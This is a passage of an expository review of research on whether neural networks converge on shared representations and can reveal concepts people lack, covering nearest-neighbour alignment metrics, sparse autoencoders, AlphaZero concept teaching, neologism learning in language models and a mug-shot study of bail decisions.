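Suppose one network processes pictures of five things and another processes their captions. For simplicity, each network represents an item by a single number, and *k* is 2.

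| Item | Picture network | Two nearest | Caption network | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | wolf, cat | 14 | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | dog, cat | 0 | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | 3 | wolf, dog | 12 | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Car | 10 | bus, cat | 18 | dog, bus | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | 12 | car, cat | 23 | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. This is only slightly above chance, because two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items, and here that is 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the chance score is about 0.01.

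The score also doesn't measure how far apart items are. If the picture network placed the car at 1,000 and the bus at 1,002, every list of neighbours would stay the same. Two networks can therefore score a perfect 1 even if the car is much farther from the cat in one than in the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows.

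Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs. Among the networks that could solve more of 19 visual tasks, the sets of neighbours for each photograph overlapped more. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the pictures. The highest score was about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, which is about sixteen times the chance level but still far from the maximum of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

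They suggest several pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Take a network *f* that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations that don't. Under some further conditions, its best solution satisfies

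⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)] + constant.

The left side measures the similarity of two representations by their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). P(*a* | *b*) is the probability of observing *a* near *b*. If orange appears four times as often near red as it does in general, the logarithm is log 4. These probabilities are properties of the events themselves, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions should arrive at the same similarities.

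Real captions leave out information, so the argument doesn't apply exactly. Text can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a photograph can hardly convey a belief in free speech. In line with this, more detailed captions gave higher scores.

One of their tests compared networks with people directly. The researchers counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs and used the counts to map the colours. They made other maps from language models' representations of colour words. Both kinds of map roughly matched a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. This supports the idea that networks converge on a human category, though pictures, texts and human vision all carry much of the same information about colour.

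### What the EPFL re-analysis corrected

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a re-analysis from the Swiss institute EPFL, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity, and they identified two causes.

Width, the number *d* of activations per item, can inflate a popular score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes each network's table of similarities between every two items and measures how well the tables agree. Two tables made from independent random numbers should score zero, but their score grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. In the comparison of pictures with captions, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the inflation was considerable. The baseline of the neighbour score, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on width.

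The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 20-layer networks have 400 pairs of layers to compare, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. The highest of 6,400 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 400.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many such shuffles show what the method reports when there is no relationship. Their calibrated score is

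*s*_cal = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative,

where *s* is the original score and τ is a threshold that at most about 5% of shuffled results exceed. If the original score were 0.30 and the threshold 0.20, the calibrated score would be 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a score based on Procrustes distance, which measures how closely two sets of points can be made to coincide, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The mutual nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. A variant of CKA that looks only at small distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the networks match in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. The researchers call this the Aristotelian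 Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and video networks.

EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article for general readers, describes the original convergence as misleading. In their own paper, the researchers more carefully treat the new hypothesis as a weaker form of the old one, since networks that agreed on the full layout would also agree on neighbours. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on shared neighbours because they found only a very weak trend with CKA, so their main result still holds. The evidence no longer supports the broader claim that networks are converging on an entire layout of the world. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order the criteria of agreement in a lattice, with the Platonic claim at the top and overlap between neighbours near the bottom.

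Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items instead of 1,024 and found that the link between ability and alignment weakens as the set grows. A plausible reason is that among a thousand pictures, a heron's nearest neighbours may be any other birds. A set of a million includes many herons, so networks have to make the same finer distinctions to pick the same ten neighbours.

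*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection, that the measured agreement may partly reflect random or spurious correlations and not a shared reality. Shuffling deals with the random correlations, but it can't remove those that are in the data for uninteresting reasons. People chose which pictures to take and how to caption them, so two networks may agree because both learned the habits of photographers and caption writers. The networks would still have converged, but on the parts of the world that people chose to photograph and describe.

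If two networks both grouped pictures by a property that no person had noticed, their neighbour score would rise just as it would for a named category, but it would not identify the property. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) therefore compares vision networks one concept at a time. The method splits network A's activations into recurring parts, records how strongly each part is present in each image, and tries to predict those strengths from network B's activations. In one example, B could reproduce A's concept of a sky background but not its concept of a blue jay's tail. The method also replaces the real strengths in A with B's predictions to test whether A's answers change. This can reveal concepts that only one network has, without any labels. Deciding whether people share or have a name for such a concept still requires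 human judgement.

### Categories and their typical members

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin over a penguin as an example of a bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the ratings from two of her studies and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the representations of more than 40 language models.

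The researchers first grouped each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model scored above chance, averaging about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

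The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close the representation of "robin" lay to that of "bird", did the same for the other items, and compared the results with people's ratings. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2, and for BERT it was 0.38. Layers that separated the categories best tended to reflect typicality less well. A model can therefore put robins and penguins in the same group as people do without representing their places in it in the same way. (Closeness to the category's name is only one way of measuring typicality, and a model might store it elsewhere.)

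The study's most striking claim is that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" categories for the sake of richer meaning. Shani and colleagues score a grouping by

ℒ = complexity + β · distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. It is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 3 bits for eight groups of one. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group. β, which the researchers set to 1, sets the balance between complexity and distortion. The score is low when there are few groups and the members of each are similar. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tried.

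The comparison favours the models because their clusters came from *k*-means, an algorithm that looks for groups with the smallest possible squared distance to their centres, which is what the distortion term measures. People's categories never had to be compact in a language model's representations, so it would be surprising if they had scored better. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact way to divide up those representations, but it doesn't show that people gave up compression in exchange for meaning. The researchers may still be right that human categories serve other purposes, such as causal reasoning. They found no link between a model's ℒ score and its performance on a test of general knowledge.

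The study can show where a model's clusters differ from human categories, but not whether the model has a useful category that people lack. Every item was a word, and psychologists had chosen the human categories. A cluster that matches none of them might be such a category or just a poor cluster. To find out, researchers would have to check what the cluster helps to predict.

### A model trained on what one infant saw

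An infant can tell many objects apart before learning their names. In 2024, Vong and colleagues built a comparable model, CVCL, from about 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. CVCL learned to match 600,285 video frames with 37,500 utterances adults had addressed to the child. It could then pick out a picture of an object if the adults had used its name.

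*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) looked in CVCL for concepts whose names the adults had not used. The researchers showed the model a set of pictures and recorded the activation of each neuron. They used CLIP, a model trained on many pictures and texts from the internet, to rate how well each of 30,427 words fitted each picture. They then labelled each neuron with the word whose ratings best matched its activations. To test a neuron labelled "rug", they showed CVCL four pictures, one of them of a rug, and took the picture that activated the neuron most as the model's answer.

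The neurons' accuracy was 76.8% for objects that the adults had never named, where guessing would give 25%. For objects that the adults had named, it was 79.5%, compared with 36.2% when CVCL matched words with pictures in its usual way. A network trained on the same footage without speech scored 78.0% on the unnamed objects. That comparison is the best evidence that the categories came from what the child saw and didn't depend on hearing language.

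There are several reasons to discount the percentages somewhat. They cover only objects for which the labelling method found a neuron, slightly under half of the 200 kinds in the test collection. A version of CVCL with random weights still yielded labels for about 28%, so some labels arise by chance, and Ke and colleagues show examples of neurons whose labels are plainly wrong. Ke and colleagues also used the test collection to choose the labels, so a neuron may have been called "rug" partly because it responded to rugs in that collection.

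The concepts are unnamed only in that the network was not given labels for them. English has the word "rug", and the method could find that concept only because the word was on its list. The experiment confirms that a network can form visual categories without being given their names, but the method could not have found a category that has no word.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

Planetary motion allows a more demanding test, because physicists know which concept to look for. Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of the planets' orbits in the early 17th century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that is proportional to the product of two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

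*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*².

Gravity also accounts for falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. But a network given a planet's past positions could predict the next one by continuing the curve, without any variable for force.

Vafa and colleagues examined such a network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of information, rather than looking for a direction that correlates with force. Many continuations fit a few examples, so the ones a network tends to produce show what kind of regularity its training has biased it towards. If a network had learned to represent orbits in terms of Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to produce continuations that agree with Newton's forces.

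The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately but did not favour Newtonian forces. When the researchers applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predicted forces, the resulting law made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the failure persisted in a network about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained on up to 20 billion tokens (units of data), and that its cause remained unclear. The result concerns one kind of fairly small network and does not show that every network would fail.

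This is a practical case of the problem that the look-up table for the eight sensors illustrated, since very good predictions did not require the variable a scientist would expect. Lacking the concept also makes a model worse at related new tasks. Across their experiments, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on inductive bias probes also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model of the world.

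A senseless force law gives no reason to think that the network has found a coherent alternative to Newton's concept. The network may instead rely on many local rules that work for the orbits in its training data. An alternative that predicted new orbits and could be applied to other problems would be a striking example of a wordless concept. The researchers did look for other tendencies that might explain the network's behaviour, but the basic test can only confirm or reject a model of the world that a researcher has already written down. The chess probes have the same limit, although the basic test measures how a network generalises and not just what information it contains.

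### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders can get around this limit because they produce candidate categories without a list of what to look for. But the candidates depend on the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model activations and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

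The effect appeared in several layers of three language models and with more than one autoencoder design. TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, was more sensitive to the seed than the older design, which penalises the total size of the active entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break up a model's activations but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

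A feature that appears with only one seed may still reflect something in the model. A language model may represent more concepts than even 131,000 entries can hold, in which case each autoencoder may learn a different selection. Two autoencoders may also divide the same material differently, as in the toy table of praise and complaints.

The instability matters most when someone claims to have found an unnamed concept. If an autoencoder produces a feature for French cooking, people can check it against what they already know. They can't do this with a feature they have no word for, so they lose the usual way of spotting an artefact. Finding the feature again with a different seed would help, and so would showing that steering with it changes the model's output. Recurrence alone isn't proof, because the autoencoders share built-in assumptions about what concepts look like.

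### What a language model can put into words

One could also ask a language model which categories it uses. The answer would cover only the representations that can influence what it writes about them. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tried to identify such representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026.

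Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens averages an activation's effect on the model's eventual output over many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The averaging should separate a lasting connection with a word such as "rain" from an effect that occurs in only one sentence. Because the lens measures effects on the output, it avoids the main weakness of ordinary probes.

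The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space and locate it in a band of intermediate layers. They compare it to global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the constant adjustment of their posture.

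Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it isn't an independent replication.

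Whether a model can verbalise a representation is a separate question from whether people have a word for it. A model might track how many brackets are open in a piece of code, which is a familiar idea, using a representation that affects its punctuation but that it cannot report. A concept without a word could also lie inside the J-space. The lens would then show it only through the existing words that the concept makes more likely, perhaps as an odd mixture of several. A researcher looking for unnamed concepts could start from such mixtures, but a model's own list of its categories would omit anything outside the J-space.

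## Experiments that extract an unnamed concept and teach it

People often grasp a category from examples before they have a word for it. Researchers can therefore show people examples of a network's unnamed category and check whether they do better on new cases. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). PNAS published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. McGrath and colleagues had already found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, but this study looked for concepts that chess players lack.

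### From a preferred line of play to a vector

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The knowledge behind such a disagreement is unlikely to be elementary, because AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

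From each position, AlphaZero's search through possible moves produces one line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line follows a plan and that some concept motivates the plan, such as making the pieces more active. They represent the concept as a vector **v** with one entry for each neuron in a layer, and solve

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

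Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising ‖**v**‖₁ leaves most entries at zero. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off later, which narrows the choice of vectors. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the preference might be arbitrary.

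Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, −1) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. The concept vector must score the preferred line at least 1 higher each time, since otherwise a vector of zeros would do. The smallest vector that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the second and third neurons no weight because only the first consistently separates the two lines.

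Finding a vector proves little, because the inequalities from a single position are easy to satisfy with thousands of numbers to adjust. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 neurons. They acknowledge that many of their vectors stood for known concepts or worked in only one position, so they needed a way to filter those out.

### Teaching another network

Their first filter was *teachability*. If a vector captures a useful concept, a weaker network should be able to learn the concept from some examples and apply it to others. The researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that had learned chess but rarely chose the right move in these positions. They trained it to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes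 and tested it on the rest.

For each concept, the student was the latest copy whose top-ranked move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers report that this rule eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. This figure shouldn't be read as the share of concepts that a network was taught but failed to learn, because the researchers tie it to the choice of student.

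A stronger teacher can improve a student with almost any material, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. Students trained on prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they matched the play on these unseen positions of copies of AlphaZero that had gone through between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. They also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. The prototypes were evidently good training material in general, so part of the gain on unseen prototypes may have come from greater overall strength rather than from learning the concept.

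### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Every grandmaster may already know a concept that proves teachable, so the researchers also tested for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all the activations in a set, and they use it as a rough estimate of the number of concepts.

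| Where measured | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input (description of the board) | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, the rank was about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games. Greater variety on the board doesn't obviously explain this, because the input rank was slightly lower for those games. The researchers therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

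They then scored each concept by how much better AlphaZero's games accounted for it than human games did:

novelty = (error when rebuilding **v** from *k* directions in human games) − (error when rebuilding **v** from *k* directions in AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

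Both sets of activations used in the novelty score come from AlphaZero's own network, so the score measures what AlphaZero represents when it processes human games, which can differ from what the players knew. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom get to use it, perhaps because their opponents avoid the positions that call for it. AlphaZero may also detect a pattern in human games that no player has noticed, and the filter would then reject a concept that is new to people. A high score is therefore better evidence that an idea is rare in human play than that it is unknown to people.

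### Four grandmasters and their scores

The people who took the test were among the strongest players in the world, all holders or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different selection for each player, in three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
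3. The player tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

The players had to work from the examples in a fixed amount of time. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it seems to be. In the continuation that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stands better. Without Black's pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

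The preprint gives only percentages for the scores, and the PNAS version gives the counts. The last row below adds them up.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last player's result is slightly inconsistent. The preprint gives 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The PNAS version changes the count to 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the old count.

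All four players improved. If each answer were independent of the others, the total gain of 22 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 points. That makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, though it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Much also depends on the first player, who supplied 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. (Dropping the most successful player is a harsh test, but with four people it matters that the result leans so heavily on one.)

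The statistics in the PNAS version are inconsistent. Schut and colleagues report that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But they also report that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. With those counts and that average, the standard error would be at least about 0.32, putting the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger study.

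### What else could have raised the scores

A larger study with the same design still wouldn't show what caused the improvement, because neither version of the paper describes a control group. Studying any batch of AlphaZero's solutions might teach a player to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is a reasonable reply, but it is a guess. They could have taught a player one concept and tested him on another. If he had improved just as much, the particular concept would have had little to do with it. They ran this kind of comparison only for the student networks.

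The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The researchers assigned them to the two tests at random, which prevents systematic bias, but one test could still have received easier puzzles by chance. Each test had four puzzles per concept, so solving one easy puzzle raises the score for that concept by 25 percentage points.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so a matching answer is usually a good one, but a player could lose a point for a different move that was just as good. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also marked a matching move wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the score depend on someone's judgement of the reasoning.

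A more basic objection is that the players may have lacked calculation (working out concrete sequences of moves) rather than a concept. In the bishop puzzle, the point of the odd retreat becomes clear only several moves later, with the queen sacrifice. A player could find the retreat without any general idea by calculating far enough, or have the idea and still miss the move by calculating badly. Schut and colleagues say they are looking for new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge, as distinct from raw computing power. Their puzzles don't separate the three cleanly, because AlphaZero's solutions come from a search.

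Two facts suggest that calculation alone doesn't explain the players' improvement. World-class players don't become noticeably better at calculating by studying 12 or 16 solved puzzles. The student networks also improved at picking a move without any search, so a network, at least, can learn something from the prototypes other than calculation. The players may have learned which moves are worth calculating. Chess players would recognise that as a large part of what a chess concept is for, but it is hard to distinguish from a general alertness to strange moves.

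### New concepts or new combinations

The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". In another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop move, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. If experts can't say what unites the examples, perhaps the vector picks out one category for AlphaZero while the player learned two or three separate tricks.

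The researchers think the novelty often lies in combining known ideas. Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness, sacrifice material and improve a badly placed piece, but AlphaZero uses these ideas together in positions where people would not think to. In a graph the researchers made to link the discovered concept to named ones, it was connected to "space" (how much of the board a side controls) and to recapturing pieces. They speculate that human players have stronger assumptions about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that people play to beat other people, who tire and run short of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

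On this account, the concepts are less alien than the phrase "superhuman knowledge" suggests. They combine ideas that already have names, and many are new mainly in where and how to apply those ideas. A recurring combination can still deserve its own name, since most named chess ideas are also combinations of simpler ones.

### Adding a word to a frozen language model

The chess study avoided the problem of language by teaching from examples, although Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new words. Been Kim, who worked on that study, also worked on *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for creating such words. The researchers teach a language model a new word by example and then ask the model what the word means.

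A language model turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that its first layer receives. To add a neologism, the researchers create an embedding for an invented word, starting with a copy of the embedding for a neutral word such as "accurate". They then add "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in place of the tilde, and pair each question with a response that has the desired trait. Training changes only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

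The simplest loss for this is −log *p*(response | question), but the researchers got better results from one that also rewards the model for preferring the desired response to its usual one. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and 2,100 training examples for each of seven traits: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers.

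On 100 new questions, they measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples the new word closed:

score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2 (some contained more than one). A score of 98% therefore means answers of about two sentences. Scores above 100% mean the model showed the trait more strongly than the examples did.

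To learn what a new word meant to the model, the researchers used what they call self-verbalisation, asking the model to describe the word or list synonyms. Such a description might be invented, so they checked it by *plug-in evaluation*, replacing the new word in the prompt with the description and measuring whether the same behaviour followed.

| Trait | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
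|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

It is surprising that the descriptions work at all, because training showed the model only responses that went with the new word, never a definition of it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers' own summary of this work, says that nobody has worked out when such descriptions succeed, and suggests that success may be less likely when a trait is less closely tied to particular words. That would be a serious limitation for unnamed concepts, many of which are presumably of that kind.

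A description can also pass plug-in evaluation by producing the measured behaviour, even if it doesn't mean the same thing as the word. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning incoherent or incomplete ones, with truncated sentences and missing words. Such answers would count as wrong, but so would a fluent, confident answer with a false date. The long description for this trait scored 127%, so it made the answers more wrong than the training examples.

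Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence neologism. The researchers took this for a mistake, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in the models but not among people. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out, so the difference between humans and machines may be smaller than the name suggests. Both models come from Google, so the effect may not extend to other language models.

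### Whether new concepts need new words

In their earlier position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that existing vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI. Human words stand for human concepts, but a model's concepts come from trillions of words of text and many kinds of training signal. As with the "sentiment" neuron, a human label can lead people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. A new word doesn't encourage that assumption, and people can still combine it with other words in sentences. The experiments support this last point, since Gemma responded quite well to requests that combined two neologisms or negated one.

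The "lack" experiment offers some support for the rest of the argument. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that asking Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer did not produce the terse tone that both "lack" and the neologism did. The training examples evidently shared a quality that the researchers' label left out and the neologism captured.

The main evidence against the argument is in the same table. Descriptions in ordinary English averaged 83%, compared with 92% for the new words. Single synonyms did much worse, but people don't communicate only in single words. English speakers can explain *gezelligheid* in a sentence or two, and chess players could explain a passed pawn to a beginner who had never heard the term. The results suggest that new words are more compact than old ones, which is a good reason to coin them, but not that the old ones are inadequate.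 The clearest exception is the frequent use of "like", where the new word scored 103% and the description only 32%, but that trait is easy to state in English, and the model failed to describe it.

All seven traits began as English instructions, which the researchers gave to a stronger model to write the training examples. So did five more complex traits, such as working references to islands into an answer, which came from AxBench, a collection of tests for steering language models. On four of these five, the new word did about as well as the examples written from the English description. These experiments show that the method works, but they can't show that any concept is beyond existing vocabulary, because someone had already put all of these concepts into words.

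Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a real test by using a trait defined by another machine, namely that a stronger Gemini model gives the response a higher probability. People can state that definition, but it tells them little about what such responses have in common. They trained a word for this trait together with words for shorter answers and for answers with more numbers, and could then ask for different combinations of the three. The trained word could control the higher-probability trait, which examples in the prompt generally failed to do.

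It did so for the model, however. To a person, the new word's embedding is a list of numbers, and Gemma cannot use the word in its own answers because the method only lets it read the word. A neologism lets people refer to a machine's concept and ask for it by name, but to learn what it means they have to study examples, as the grandmasters did, or rely on a description in existing words.

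## Cases where a trained model pointed scientists to a new category

A description in existing words can be all that scientists need, if nobody has applied those words to the problem before. Most discoveries that researchers credit to trained models are of this kind. A model learns to predict or imitate some data, and people then have to work out what pattern it learned, describe it and check that it holds elsewhere.

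### Faces and detention decisions

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict this decision from the pixels of mug shots taken in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They stress that they make no claim about what defendants will do, which would be phrenology.

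Given one defendant who was jailed and one who was released, the network identified the jailed one 62.5% of the time. That is a weak prediction, but judges' decisions are noisy, and the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

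To check whether the network was only detecting known features, the researchers collected ratings of skin colour and of four traits that psychologists had already studied: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Together with age, gender and race, these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed. Their guesses were modestly better than chance, and the network stayed highly predictive after the researchers controlled for the guesses.

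They then needed a way to find out what the network had picked up:

1. A second network, which generates realistic faces, altered a synthetic mug shot to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention as much as possible while changing little else.
2. Online workers saw pairs of these faces and guessed which had the higher prediction. With feedback, their accuracy rose to nearly 70%.
3. The workers described the difference in their own words, and a sizeable share of them named the same feature.
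4. Other workers rated real mug shots for that feature, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions.
5. The researchers repeated the procedure with the first feature held constant, which yielded a second one.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had outside workers name the features because researchers who interpret such pictures themselves may be projecting their own ideas onto them. The workers' answers amounted to "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and judges released defendants with either feature more often. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least. The overall rate was about 23%.

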